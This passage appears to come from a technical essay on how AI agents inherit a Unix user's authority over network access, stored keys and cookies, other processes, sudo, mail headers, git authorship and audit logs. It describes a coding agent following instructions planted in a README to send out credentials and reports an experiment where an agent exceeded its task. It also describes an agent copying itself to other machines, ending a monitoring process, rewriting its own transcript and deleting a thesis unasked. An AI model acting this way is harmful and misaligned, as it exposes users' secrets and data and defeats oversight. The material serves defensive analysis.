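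Rodney could very likely change file permissions, although Etzioni and colleagues do not print a description of chmod and their listing for wc alone does not prove it. Another of their examples is a *maintain* goal, a condition that Rodney should constantly try to keep true, which requires every file in a directory to be readable and writable by the group. Both requirements carry the satisfy label, and Rodney could not have enforced them without a command that sets permission bits.

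A maintain goal of this kind gives the softbot the owner's discretion over permissions for as long as it runs. If ana later removed the group's write permission from a file to keep a final version unchanged, Rodney would restore it the next time it checked. The kernel would accept both changes because both would come from processes with her uid.

The designers introduced find-out to avoid a different danger, which they illustrated with Rodney looking for a file named core-dump to delete. If the planner could meet the naming condition by any means, it might rename paper.tex to core-dump and then delete it. Renaming a file within a directory and deleting it both require write permission on the directory, so the kernel would allow both steps. The find-out label rules out the plan before any command reaches the kernel.

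That label cannot protect paper.tex when the goal is to bring disk use below 90 percent. This must be a satisfy goal because the user wants the disk to change, and the planner may meet it by deleting files unless another label, *hands-off*, forbids deletion.

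## Network access, stored credentials and the user's other processes

File permission bits do not apply to network connections. When ana's agent connects to a remote computer, the kernel has no owner or mode to compare with the agent's uid, and an ordinary Unix system lets any user's process make the connection. The agent's access on the remote computer depends on whether that computer authenticates it as ana.

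### Opening and accepting connections

A program reaches another machine through a *socket*, its end of a network connection. It gives the kernel the other machine's address and a *port*, a number that identifies a service on that machine. Web servers usually listen on port 443. The local end has a port too. If the program hasn't chosen one, the kernel assigns a random free port, according to the Linux manual's *ip(7)* page.

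Traditionally, only a privileged process may claim a local port below 1024. On Linux, that means a process with the capability CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE. Ana's agent therefore can't start a web server on port 443, but it can on port 8443. The rule keeps ordinary users from posing as the machine's official services. Linux makes this limit configurable. It defaults to 1024, and setting it to 0 removes the restriction, according to *Fix a documentation bug wrt. ip_unprivileged_port_start*, a patch to the kernel's documentation.

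The kernel checks file access and network connections separately, so it allows a process to open a connection regardless of what the process has already read. If ana can read a private letter, her agent can read it too and then send the text to any address the machine can reach.

An administrator can block destinations with a firewall. Linux firewall rules can also select traffic by uid, but a rule that blocked traffic from uid 1000 would block ana's browser along with her agent.

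Some services accept connections only from the machine they run on, through the address 127.0.0.1. Developers often run a test database this way without a password, because other machines can't reach it. The agent runs on the same machine, so it can use the database as freely as ana can.

### Logins from trusted hosts

At the time of the softbots, one Unix machine often relied on another to identify a user. The usual program for this was rlogin, which opens a terminal session on a remote machine. According to *BSD Rlogin* (Kantor, 1991), the client sends the user's name on the client machine, the name of the account wanted on the server, and the terminal's type and speed. If the server trusts the client's machine, it can skip the password.

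An administrator lists trusted machines in /etc/hosts.equiv. People logged in to a listed machine can access accounts of the same name without a password, according to the Linux manual's *hosts.equiv(5)* page. A user can do the same for a single account with a .rhosts file in the home directory.

Suppose ana works on a machine called desk. Her site is hosted on a machine called web, which lists desk as trusted. Her agent runs `rlogin web`.

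1. The rlogin program traditionally belongs to the super-user and has the set-user-ID bit, so it can claim a low port on desk. It looks up the name for its real uid, which is still 1000, and sends "ana".
2. The server on web checks that the connection comes from a port between 512 and 1023. If it doesn't, the server aborts the connection, according to the BSD manual page *rlogind(8)*.
3. The server looks up the host name for the connection's source address and finds desk on its list.
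4. It starts a shell for ana's account on web, with whatever uid that account has there.

The low port is meant to show that a privileged program sent the name. Without that check, bob could write a client that sent "ana". The scheme works as long as desk reports the correct user, which it does here because the agent has ana's uid.

According to EdgeBSD's *rhosts(5)*, the .rhosts file must belong to the user, and nobody else can have write access to it. This stops bob from adding himself to ana's list. But a process with ana's uid on web can edit the file, and a machine that her agent added would stay trusted after the agent exited.

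Kantor warned that an intruder who gets into one machine can then enter every machine that trusts it. He reported that many people considered it a workable compromise to allow password-free logins from a single workstation to the other machines, but not between those machines. This helps against an intruder who starts on one of the other machines. But an agent would most likely run on the workstation, from which it could log in to all the others without a password.

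### Softbots on other machines

The Internet Softbot, the 1994 successor to Rodney, could run two other network programs, ftp to transfer files and telnet to open a terminal session. Etzioni and Weld give the example request "Get all of Ginsberg's technical reports that aren't already stored locally." The softbot works out which reports are missing and fetches them with ftp.

Many ftp archives of the time let anyone log in as "anonymous", so access didn't depend on the local uid. Private accounts normally required a password for ftp or telnet. A softbot would have needed to get the password from its user or from a file, and Etzioni and Weld don't describe how theirs got one.

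Etzioni and colleagues listed a softbot's ability to copy itself to another machine among the abilities that set it apart from a shell script. They said the softbots they had built so far had only a small subset of these abilities, and they reported no case of one copying itself, so the claim is best read as a statement of what Unix allowed.

To copy itself to a second machine, the softbot needs a login that the machine accepts, permission to write files in the account, and fork and exec. A trusted-host entry would let it log in without a password. The copy would then run under the user's account on the second machine and would keep running if the original were stopped.

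### File servers that accept a uid

The Network File System (NFS) lets a machine use directories on another machine's disk as if they were local. Many universities and companies keep home directories on an NFS server.

When ana's agent opens one of these files, the kernel on desk sends a request to the server. Under the traditional method, AUTH_SYS, each request carries the process's effective uid, effective group and supplementary groups, which the server uses to check access, as Eisler (1999) explains in *NFS Version 2 and Version 3 Security Issues*. The credential also has an arbitrary identifier and the client machine's name, according to Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide*. It contains no password or signature, and the server applies the usual owner, group and other rule to the numbers the client supplied.

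Two people whose machines happen to give them the same uid can therefore modify each other's files on the server, as Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns. A client's super-user would be more dangerous still, so servers by default use *root squashing*, which treats requests from uid 0 as coming from "nobody", an account with few rights. As a result, an agent that ana starts through sudo may lose access to her files on the server. It can regain access by switching to uid 1000, and it can reach bob's files by switching to 1001.

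Many servers also require NFS requests to come from a port below 1024. Eisler advises against relying on this. Many operating systems let any user use any port, and on a single-user desktop the user may know the super-user's password or can get super-user rights through physical access to the machine.

A stronger method uses Kerberos, in which the user proves her identity with an encrypted ticket. Bob can no longer pass for ana by sending her user ID. But ana's own processes must be able to use her ticket, so her agent's requests still count as hers.

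AUTH_SYS remains common. It is the default on Linux servers, according to the Linux manual page *exports(5)*. *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (Noveck, 2026), a draft revision of the standard, says that AUTH_SYS "continued to be used heavily" and that earlier specifications were wrong to present it as optional without explaining the risks. The draft would tell clients not to use it unprotected, but existing systems would remain compliant. Administrators can already require encrypted connections for AUTH_SYS exports, according to the current *exports(5)*. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the client still supplies the uid inside it.

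### Keys, tokens and cookies

Most remote services today require a secret and don't check the local uid. The secret is usually in a file that ana's processes can read, so the local uid still determines which processes can use it.

SSH, the encrypted successor to rlogin, commonly uses a pair of keys. Ana's account on web lists her public key, and the matching private key is in her home directory on desk. When she logs in, her SSH program signs data specific to that connection with the private key. The server verifies the signature with the public key and accepts anyone who can produce a valid one. The private key's file normally has mode 600, so bob can't read it, but Ana's agent can because it runs as her user.

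Ana can encrypt the key file with a passphrase. To avoid typing it for every connection, she would probably unlock the key once and load it into ssh-agent, a helper program unrelated to AI agents. Other programs request signatures from ssh-agent, which they find through an environment variable. The coding agent inherits that variable, so it can log in to web without reading the key. A hardware key that requires a touch for each signature would prevent this, as long as ana notices which request she is approving.

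Cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage, issue access keys and *tokens*. A token is a string that a program sends with each request to show that the request is authorized. The provider's command-line tools save tokens in ana's home directory or read them from environment variables. The service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the requested action. Ordinarily it doesn't check which program sent the token, although some newer tokens name both the user and the agent. Unlike a uid, a token can be limited to specific actions. Ana could give her agent a token that only allows it to read a single storage area, but this limits the agent only if it can't also read her broader tokens.

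Browser cookies work similarly. After ana logs in to a website with her password and any second factor, such as a code from her phone, the site gives her browser a session cookie, which the browser returns with every later request. The site treats whoever sends a valid cookie as ana, and normally doesn't require the password or second factor again until the session ends. Browsers save cookies in the user's home directory. Many encrypt them with a key from the operating system's password store, which helps protect them from someone who copies the disk. The protection against other programs run by the same user varies, because some stores check which program is requesting the key and others provide it to any process in the user's session. An agent that controls ana's browser doesn't need to read the cookies, because the browser sends them for it.

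A copied secret still works after the agent has exited, and it works from another machine unless the service ties it to a device or network address. Ana has to cancel it with the service that accepts it, because stopping the process or changing a file's mode won't disable it.

### A coding agent with cloud credentials

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Hardik Goel of Microsoft examines agents that run in the cloud. Goel describes an agent as a combination of a language model, tools, an execution environment and the authority available to it. Risk arises when that authority exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent's tools pass it on.

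In a hypothetical scenario, a coding agent searches a repository, runs tests and writes documentation inside a *container*, a set of processes with its own restricted view of the machine. The shell it needs for this work also gets API keys (secrets for using online services) from the environment, a network connection to internal services and write access to a shared file system. An attacker puts instructions in the project's README file that present certain shell commands as part of the code analysis. The agent runs the commands, which send its credentials to the attacker. This can happen without a bug in any of the software involved.

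An agent can also affect machines it never logs in to. Many projects have an automated pipeline that tests and publishes new code, often with credentials for the live system. An agent allowed to start the pipeline or change its scripts can use those credentials indirectly, even if its own container holds none. On ana's laptop, permission to push code to the site's repository could have the same effect.

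Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The agent had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four tests ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reaching a secret or using a privileged tool it didn't need.

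| Test | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available but not needed | shorter list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7, 6 |
| Instructions planted in repository files | filter on file contents | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10, 10 |
| Secrets in environment variables | secrets removed from the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10, 10 |
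| Pipeline script that sends out secrets | policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10, 10 |

The third test bears most directly on inherited authority. The agent completed its task every time without the secrets, so it did not need them, and removing them added only 23 seconds. The filter on file contents added about 54 minutes because of repeated attempts, and half the runs were still unsafe. According to Goel, the filter did poorly because planted instructions are hard to distinguish from material the agent needs.

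Ten runs are too few to establish a rate. A safeguard that failed 26 percent of the time would still produce ten clean runs about one time in twenty, since 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05. The tasks were also synthetic, and Goel offers the figures to illustrate the risks, not to estimate how often they occur. The result for environment variables is credible anyway, because a command can't leak a variable that isn't in its environment. On a personal machine, however, the user's other processes may contain copies of the same secret.

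### The user's other processes

While her coding agent works, ana may have an editor, a browser and several terminals open, all running as uid 1000. Unix lets one user's processes affect each other in several ways.

The simplest is a *signal*, a short message that can pause or end a process. The Linux manual's *kill(2)* page gives the rule for sending one:

```
may_signal(sender, target):
    sender is privileged
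    or sender's real or effective uid == target's real or saved uid
```

The agent can therefore close ana's editor, losing her unsaved text. It can also end a program she started under her own account to monitor the agent. The same rule lets her stop the agent from another terminal, though she also has to stop any processes it has left running.

A debugger needs more than signals. It uses the system call *ptrace* to look into another process's memory and change it, and the kernel applies a stricter test. In simplified form, the rule on the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page is:

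```
may_inspect(caller, target):
    caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE
    or ( target's real, effective and saved uids  == caller's uid
         and target's real, effective and saved groups == caller's group
         and target is "dumpable"
         and target has no capabilities that caller lacks )
```

The set-user-ID program passwd shows the difference between permission to signal a process and permission to inspect it. When ana runs passwd, only its real uid is hers. Her agent can send it a signal because that one match is enough, but can't inspect it because all three uids would have to match. A program can also switch off its *dumpable* attribute to stop the user's other processes from accessing its memory. The kernel does this automatically for programs that gain privilege when they start.

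Once this test is passed, security modules can still refuse. One of them, Yama, exists because of the danger from processes of the same user. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page gives the example of an attacker who takes over a chat program and uses it to extract credentials from the user's browser or SSH sessions. It has four settings:

- **0:** no restriction beyond the test above.
- **1, the default:** a process may attach only to its own descendants, or to a process that has named it as a permitted debugger.
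- **2:** only a process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE may attach.
- **3:** nobody may attach, and the setting can't be changed back while the system is running.

With the default setting, ana's agent can attach to programs it started, but not to the browser she opened from her desktop.

Yama restricts only attaching to another process. Linux treats reading another process's environment as less dangerous, so it has to pass the first test but not Yama's. An agent that starts with an empty environment may therefore still be able to read an access key from the environment of ana's other terminals. For Goel's safeguard to work fully on ana's laptop, she would have to keep the key out of those terminals too, or hide her other processes from the agent.

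User namespaces weaken Yama further. Processes outside a user namespace that run under its creator's uid have full capabilities inside it, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. According to the Linux manual, if another of ana's programs sandboxes itself in a user namespace, processes with her uid outside that namespace can attach to it even under settings 1 and 2.

The ssh-agent helper switches off its dumpable attribute, so ana's coding agent can't read the key from the helper's memory. But the helper still signs requests from her processes, so the coding agent can use the key without copying it.

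Processes can also influence each other through files. Ana's shell reads a startup file whenever it begins, and a line that her agent adds there will run in later sessions. Her other programs can change the agent's configuration in the same way. Balassiano (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk with Golan Myers, announces vulnerabilities in Docker Desktop, Lens Desktop and Claude Desktop that can be exploited with only the ability to write to a configuration file. According to the abstract, "same user" now means a person plus every autonomous process acting for that person. Both speakers work for a security company, and the abstract gives no technical detail, but the permission rules allow any of ana's programs to rewrite another's settings.

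### Cached sudo approval and powerful groups

After ana enters her password to run a command with sudo, she can typically use sudo again without it for five to fifteen minutes. By default, this applies only in the same terminal. If she installs a package with sudo and then starts her agent in that terminal, the agent may be able to run commands as the superuser without a password until the time is up. If the agent runs its commands in a separate terminal session, sudo will require the password again.

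Sudo checks the caller's real uid against the administrator's rules and looks for a recent approval in its own records. It doesn't check whether ana typed the second command. She can cancel the approval with `sudo -k`, and an administrator can set the approval period to zero. On some machines the rules don't require a password, so the agent doesn't have to wait for ana to use sudo first.

Group membership can give the agent similar power without sudo. Docker, a program for running containers, ordinarily has a background process that runs as the super-user and takes requests through a local socket, which is a special file. File permissions control access to this socket, and they let members of the docker group write to it. A member can request a container with access to any directory on the machine, so membership is roughly equivalent to being the super-user. Developers often join the docker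 group for convenience, and their agents inherit the membership and can't drop it. On many Linux systems, members of the disk group can also read and write the disk directly, which bypasses the permissions on individual files.

### Where each kind of authority is held

| Authority | Where it is | Who checks it, and what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | no stored permission | the local kernel, which normally allows them, and any firewall |
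| Listening on ports below 1024 | the process's capabilities | the local kernel |
| Trusted-host login | the remote machine's hosts.equiv or .rhosts file | the remote login server: source port, host name and user name |
| NFS files under AUTH_SYS | the uid and groups of the local process | the file server: the numbers in each request |
| SSH login | a private key file, or the memory of ssh-agent | the SSH server: a signature |
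| Cloud services | tokens or keys in files and environment variables | the provider: validity, expiry and scope |
| Websites | session cookies in the browser's files | the website: a valid session |
| Signals to other processes | the uids of both processes | the local kernel |
| Another process's memory and environment | the uids, groups and attributes of both processes | the local kernel, with Yama checking attachment only |
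| Super-user commands through sudo | the administrator's rules and sudo's record of recent approval | sudo: real uid, terminal and time |
| Control of Docker | membership of the docker group | the local kernel: write permission on the socket |

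## Mail, authorship and logs in the user's name

When ana's agent sends a message, changes her website's code or deletes a file, other people usually trace the action by the name attached to it, which is normally ana's. Software fills in that name from her uid, her settings, or the account whose password or token the agent used.

### How a message gets its sender

A Unix machine traditionally has a local mail program, which accepts messages from the machine's processes and sends them on. Exim and Postfix are two common ones. Suppose ana's agent gives Exim a message that has a recipient and some text but no sender. According to Exim's *Message processing*, a chapter from an older edition of its manual, Exim calls the library function getpwuid to look up the user who called it in the list of accounts. It takes ana's login name from her entry, along with her full name if there is one, and adds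 the machine's mail domain:

`From: ana@desk.example`

A message also has an *envelope sender*, the address that mail servers pass to one another and use for reporting failed deliveries. The recipient normally sees the From line, which is in the message's *header*, the labelled lines above the text. The two addresses can differ, just as the return address on a paper envelope can differ from the signature inside.

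Any process can write its own From line. The envelope sender is harder to change, because Exim normally sets it to the caller's login name unless the administrator has listed the caller as a *trusted user*.

Postfix is more permissive. Its sendmail command has an -f option that sets the envelope sender. Postfix's *SENDMAIL(1)* warns that the command doesn't enforce a security policy on its arguments and relies on Unix to limit the caller by its effective uid and groups. Ana's agent could therefore put bob's address in both places. But Postfix records the uid of the process that submitted the message. A log excerpt in the forum thread *what does the userid in received by header indicate* shows this uid in both Postfix's own log and a Received line, which travels with the message. The forged message would contain "from userid 1000", and bob could point out that his uid is 1001. Most mail readers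 hide Received lines, so the recipient would have to look for it.

The older sendmail program, whose command line both imitate, once let only trusted users override the sender. O'Reilly's *Trusted Users* explains why some programs needed to. The rmail program delivered mail from other machines and ran under the uid of the uucp account, so without the override, all that mail would have appeared to come from uucp. Mail programs therefore had to handle processes that sent messages written by someone else well before anyone built a softbot.

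Etzioni and colleagues had Rodney mail login notices to its user, and these probably came from the user's own address.

Today ana's laptop more often sends mail through a provider's server, but an agent that uses her saved login still sends mail from her address.

### The secretary in the mail standard

*Internet Message Format* (RFC 5322; Resnick, 2008) uses the From field for the people or systems responsible for writing a message and the Sender field for the agent responsible for transmitting it. "Agent" has its everyday meaning here. If a secretary sends a message for someone else, the secretary's address goes in Sender and the author's in From.

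A message should have no Sender line when its author also transmits it. Resnick warns against reading the line's absence as missing information, because it means that the author also sent the message. When ana's agent composes a message and hands it to Exim, the header has ana in From and no Sender. Under the standard, this means that ana wrote and sent the message herself.

The standard's 1982 ancestor, RFC 822, deals with programs more directly. In the *Standard for ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982), Sender identifies the "AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends the mail, and a login name that several agents share is not enough. Ana and her agent share exactly such a name. The document also strongly recommends that Sender refer to the human responsible for a program, since programs "cannot be held accountable for their behavior". A line in that spirit might be:

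`Sender: "Site agent, run by Ana" <ana@desk.example>`

The two standards also define From differently: in RFC 822 (1982) it names whoever wished the message to be sent, and in Resnick (2008) it names whoever is responsible for writing it. Suppose ana tells her agent to let bob know that the site will be down tonight, and the agent writes the message. From should be ana under RFC 822, but it could arguably be the agent under Resnick's definition, which allows the author to be a system. If the agent writes to bob without being asked, ana neither wished for the message nor wrote it, but Exim still fills in her name.

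The 2008 definition was still current in spring 2026, with a revision awaiting publication, according to *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* from the IETF, the body that maintains internet standards.

By default, Exim compares the From address of a local message with the caller's login name and adds a Sender line if they differ. In the table, none of the callers is a trusted user, and the agent in the last row has its own account, siteagent.

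| Who composes the message | uid of the process | From | Sender line that Exim adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ana | 1000 | ana | none |
| ana's agent | 1000 | ana | none |
| ana's agent, posing as bob | 1000 | bob | ana |
| an agent with its own account | 1002 | ana | siteagent |

The last row matches the secretary's case, and it happens without any action by the agent. Some mail readers display such a message as coming from one address "on behalf of" another. An Exim user asked how to avoid this, and Vineet (2003), in *How to avoid differing 'Sender: ' and 'From: '*, pointed to the trusted-users setting.

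An agent in the second row can't easily produce the same header. If it adds a Sender line naming itself, Exim removes the line by default because the caller is untrusted. Exim then doesn't add a Sender line of its own, because From matches the login name. The agent would have to identify itself in the text or in another header line, perhaps Auto-Submitted, which Exim uses to mark its own failure reports as machine-generated.

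### SodaBot's shared mailbox

*SodaBot* (Coen, 1994), an MIT master's thesis, describes an agent system built largely around mail. Each user had a background program, the *basic software agent*, which ran smaller agent programs for jobs such as scheduling meetings. The user usually started the background program by typing its name at the Unix prompt, so it would have inherited the user's uid.

By default, a SodaBot agent and its owner shared a mailbox. Mail for an agent program went to the owner's address with an extra header line, such as `SodaBot: <Pollster>`. The basic agent checked for new mail every few seconds and picked out the messages meant for its programs. On networked disks, a program that wrote to the mailbox file could destroy arriving mail. SodaBot therefore put the owner's remaining messages in a second file, and the owner had to set the mail reader to use that file.

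The agent could also have its own address, as bots at Bell Laboratories did, but on some systems setting one up required super-user access. On those systems, a user without an administrator's help had to share an identity with the agent.

Coen doubted that people would download and install "a random program capable of autonomously sending e-mail in their name". The thesis lists this unease as one of three obstacles to building software agents, along with the difficulty of writing them and of distributing them. SodaBot's owners could require the agent to get explicit permission before sending mail and restrict programs received from others.

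One of Coen's sample programs handled approvals for publishing reports at MIT's AI laboratory. It worked like this:

1. The author of a report mailed the program the names of two signers and the location of the file.
2. Each signer's agent displayed the request and offered to show the report.
3. If the signer approved, the agent mailed the publications office a sentence beginning "I grant authorization to", followed by the author's name and the file.
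4. The office's agent displayed the sender's name and saved the message as a record.

The office received a first-person statement that a program had written. Only the sender's name and the office's trust in the program connected the statement to the signer's decision. Another process with the signer's uid could have mailed the same sentence without asking anyone. SodaBot's permission setting would not have prevented this, because it covered only mail sent through SodaBot. Coen acknowledged that protection against malicious adversaries was at best a peripheral concern in the design.

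SodaBot also kept detailed, readable logs of its activity in a directory under the owner's home, where the owner's other processes could ordinarily change them.

### Who wrote the code

Most developers record changes to code with a program called git. Each recorded change, or *commit*, has an *author* and a *committer*, with a name, an e-mail address and a time for each. They resemble the From and Sender fields of an e-mail. If bob mails ana a correction and she adds it to the project, git can list bob as the author and ana as the committer.

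Git normally takes both names from ana's configuration file. Her agent's git commands read the same file, so by default ana is both author and committer of the agent's changes. A commit might contain:

```
author Ana <ana@desk.example> 1796133731 +0000
committer Ana <ana@desk.example> 1796133731 +0000

Repair broken links

Co-authored-by: Site Agent <agent@vendor.example>
```

The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. Git doesn't check whether a name belongs to the person running it, so an agent could identify itself without any privilege by setting the environment variables GIT_AUTHOR_NAME and GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL for its git commands. Ana would then appear only as the committer.

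Coding agents have more commonly used the `Co-authored-by` line, which is ordinary text in the commit message. GitHub, a site that hosts git projects, recognises the line and displays a second author. Claude Code has added it by default, but users can turn this off. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent, introduced in 2025, instead lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

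If the line is missing, ana may still not have written the code. Her agent may not add one, she may have turned that setting off, or someone may have dropped the line when combining several commits. If the line is present, it doesn't show which parts the agent wrote.

A developer such as ana can also sign commits cryptographically. The signature shows that whoever made the commit could use ana's signing key. Her coding agent may be able to use that key, as it may her SSH login key.

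When ana's agent uploads the commit, the hosting site identifies the uploader by an SSH key or token, regardless of the names in the commit. Comments and approvals made with ana's token also appear under her account. If a project requires a second person to approve each change, bob's agent can propose a change under his account and ana's agent can approve it under hers. The site then counts two people, though neither may have read the code. A site can avoid the confusion by registering the agent as a separate application with its own name.

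### Records on the machine

A file's owner is the simplest local record, but it is uid 1000 whether ana or her agent created the file. If the agent edits an existing file, the modification time changes but the owner doesn't. If the agent deletes the file, only the directory is left to examine, with a new modification time.

Ana's shell also keeps a history of the commands she types. A shell that an agent starts for a single command doesn't normally add to it. If a deletion is missing from the history, that is weak evidence that ana didn't delete the file herself, because she could have used another program and any of her processes can edit the history file.

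An administrator can turn on *process accounting*, which makes the kernel write a short record when a process ends, so an agent that is still running has no record yet. The record includes the command's name, the uid, the start time, the processor time and the terminal. It doesn't include the command's arguments, so `rm paper.tex` and `rm core` both appear as `rm`.

The Linux audit system gives each process an *audit login uid*, or auid, separate from the uids that the kernel uses for permissions. The login program sets it when the user ana logs in, and every process she starts inherits it. After that, a process can change its auid only if it has the capability CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL and the administrator hasn't locked the value.

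Fork, exec and set-user-ID programs do not change a process's auid. If ana's agent runs a command through sudo, the command's uid is 0 but its auid is still 1000. If bob uses sudo to run a command as ana, the command has uid 1000 and auid 1001. A service started at boot, without a login, normally has auid 4294967295, which means "not set".

Ritchie's remedy for misuse was to find out afterwards which user was responsible. The auid makes this easier when people switch between accounts. It doesn't distinguish ana from her agent, because her processes and the agent's descend from the same login.

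The audit system also numbers each login session. If ana opened a separate login for her agent, for instance by connecting to her own machine over SSH, the agent's processes would have the same auid as hers but a different session number. An investigator could then tell the agent's activity from ana's, provided that she kept the two in separate sessions and noted which session was which.

### One deletion in the audit log

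Suppose ana asks her coding agent to free some disk space. It runs `rm -f paper.tex; df /home` in her thesis directory, which deletes the only copy of the thesis and then displays the disk use. An administrator had earlier told the audit system to record changes in that directory. Without such a rule, the log would normally have no entry for the deletion. This one is invented and shortened:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796133731.337:5120): syscall=263 success=yes
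    ppid=2190 pid=2191 auid=1000 uid=1000 euid=1000 tty=pts1 ses=4
    comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="thesis"
type=CWD cwd="/home/ana/thesis"
type=PATH name="paper.tex" mode=0100444 ouid=1000 nametype=DELETE
```

On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, system call 263 is unlinkat, a variant of unlink. The "o" in ouid stands for the file's owner.

| Investigator's question | Answer from the entry |
|---|---|
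| What happened, and when? | a process deleted /home/ana/thesis/paper.tex at 14:02:11 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| Which program made the system call? | /usr/bin/rm, as process 2191 |
| Whose permissions did it use? | ana's, with effective uid 1000 |
| Whose login did it descend from? | ana's, in session 4 |
| Which program started rm? | only a number, process 2190 |
| Did ana type the command, or did the agent choose it? | no answer |
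| What had ana asked the agent to do? | no answer |
| Had the agent read instructions from someone else? | no answer |
| What was in the file? | no answer |

If ana had typed the same command in the same terminal, the entry would differ only in the time, the event number and the process numbers. Process 2190 was the shell that the agent started for this command, and it has since exited. If the administrator also records every exec, the investigator can look up 2190, find that its parent was 2140, and identify 2140 as the agent. The investigator also has to match the times, because Linux reuses process numbers.

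Even this chain doesn't prove that the model chose the command. Some coding agents let the user run a shell command directly from the agent's prompt, and the resulting process has the same ancestors. The log may also omit the name of the agent's program. For example, if the agent is written in Python, the log may identify its executable only as python3.

Many coding agents save a transcript of each session, with the user's requests, the text the model read and the commands it issued. For this deletion, the transcript could show that ana had asked for disk space and had never mentioned her thesis. It is the best evidence of what she wanted, but it is easier to falsify than the audit log, because the audit log normally belongs to the super-user, while the transcript is usually in ana's home directory, where the agent and her other processes can rewrite it. An employer who wanted to rely on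 transcripts would have to copy each line, as soon as the agent wrote it, to an account or machine where ana's processes could not change it.

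## Why the permission check cannot see what the user intended

The kernel decides whether to allow a deletion based on the identity of the process, the permissions on the directory and the kind of access requested. This information doesn't include what the user intended, so the result is the same whether ana or her agent chose the deletion. A more sophisticated check on the same information couldn't distinguish the two cases either.

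### Same inputs, same answer

The kernel's file check is a function of four inputs:

`answer = f(identity, object, mode bits, requested access)`

The permission check's inputs include the process's identity, given by its effective uid and groups, and the object with its owner and group. If two requests match on every input, the check returns the same answer for both. More elaborate rules would not change this, so the check could distinguish the two requests only if it had a further input.

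Suppose ana has copied her thesis to another disk and types `rm -f paper.tex` to remove the old file. Now suppose she has no copy, and her agent runs the same command to free disk space.

| | Ana types the command | The agent chooses the command |
|---|---|---|
| Effective uid | 1000 | 1000 |
| Directory that holds the file | thesis, owner 1000 | thesis, owner 1000 |
| Mode of the directory | 755 | 755 |
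| Access needed | write and search | write and search |
| Kernel's answer | allow | allow |
| Does ana want the file gone? | yes | no |

The rows differ only in the last line, which the kernel doesn't have.

An administrator can use a Linux security module such as AppArmor to apply rules that depend on which program is running. The kernel could then refuse the agent a deletion that it allows ana's shell. But these rules don't separate the deletions ana would want from the ones she wouldn't, because the agent makes both.

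Ana's own typing doesn't prove what she intended either, since she may mistype a name or forget what a file contains, but people who type `rm paper.tex` usually want to delete that file.

### The smallest possible number of errors

Suppose ana's agent tries to delete ten files from one directory, and the permission check receives the same inputs each time. She would want eight of the deletions but not the other two. If the directory is writable, all ten succeed, which gives two errors. If it is read-only and the agent doesn't change the mode, all ten fail, which gives eight. No single setting gives fewer than two errors. In general, with w wanted and u unwanted requests, the minimum number of errors is the smaller of w and u.

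The better setting depends on how harmful each error is, as well as how many there are. Suppose an unwanted deletion is c times as bad for ana as the refusal of a deletion she wanted. Allowing everything then does 2c units of harm and refusing everything does 8, so she should refuse once c is above 4. Losing the only copy of a thesis is easily that bad. But a read-only directory also stops her from creating new files in it, so she would soon make it writable again.

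She can do better by making the inputs differ. If she moves the eight disposable files to a directory called scratch and makes only thesis read-only, the kernel gets all ten right. For several groups of requests, each with its own inputs, the minimum is the sum of the smaller numbers:

`min(w1, u1) + min(w2, u2) + ...`

Permission bits can therefore express what ana wants if she sorts her files before the agent starts and the agent doesn't change their modes. This is harder when the right permissions depend on the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that deleting an e-mail may be right or wrong depending on whether the goal is to clear out trash or to erase sensitive messages. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an agent with a tool for sending money. The agent needs the tool when the user asks it to refund someone but should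 never use it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, so a fixed rule about the tool will be wrong for one of these requests.

In practice, administrators tend to allow too much. Jaeger (2024) explains in *Has Access Control Become the Weak Link?* that a program will fail if it lacks a permission it needs, so policies have to include more than each program strictly requires.

### A hostile program

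In her 1987 guide, Jordan writes that DAC has a "fundamental flaw" because it restricts access solely by the requester's identity, which makes it vulnerable to Trojan horses. A Trojan horse is a program with a useful function and a hidden one that exploits the permissions of the person who runs it.

Her example has an honest user, Doe, and a dishonest one, Drake.

1. Doe keeps sensitive data in DOESFILE and sets its access list so that only he can read it.
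2. Drake writes a useful program and hides in it a function that copies DOESFILE.
3. Drake creates DRAKESFILE, which Doe's processes may write to and Drake's may read.
4. Drake tells Doe how useful the program is, and Doe runs it.
5. The program does its advertised job. It also reads DOESFILE and writes the contents to DRAKESFILE.

On Unix, DOESFILE could have mode 600 and DRAKESFILE mode 622. The kernel would allow the read because the process has Doe's uid, and the write because everyone may write to DRAKESFILE. Doe would notice neither. Jordan advises anyone who faces a serious threat to assume that unevaluated software contains Trojan horses, and not to rely on DAC alone.

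Her strongest remedy is a mandatory policy, which gives the check another input. Doe and his file get the level "sensitive", Drake and his file get "non-sensitive", and a process at one level may not write to a file at a lower one. The program can still read DOESFILE, but the system refuses the write to DRAKESFILE. However, the levels describe the data, not Doe's wishes. The system would refuse the write even if Doe wanted Drake to have the file, and the rule doesn't stop the program from deleting DOESFILE, because both are at the same level.

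### Hardy's confused deputy

In Jordan's example, the program's author is malicious. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about a program written in good faith. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, on an operating system with protection much like that of Unix.

The company kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on language use and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users were not supposed to write there, so the administrators gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

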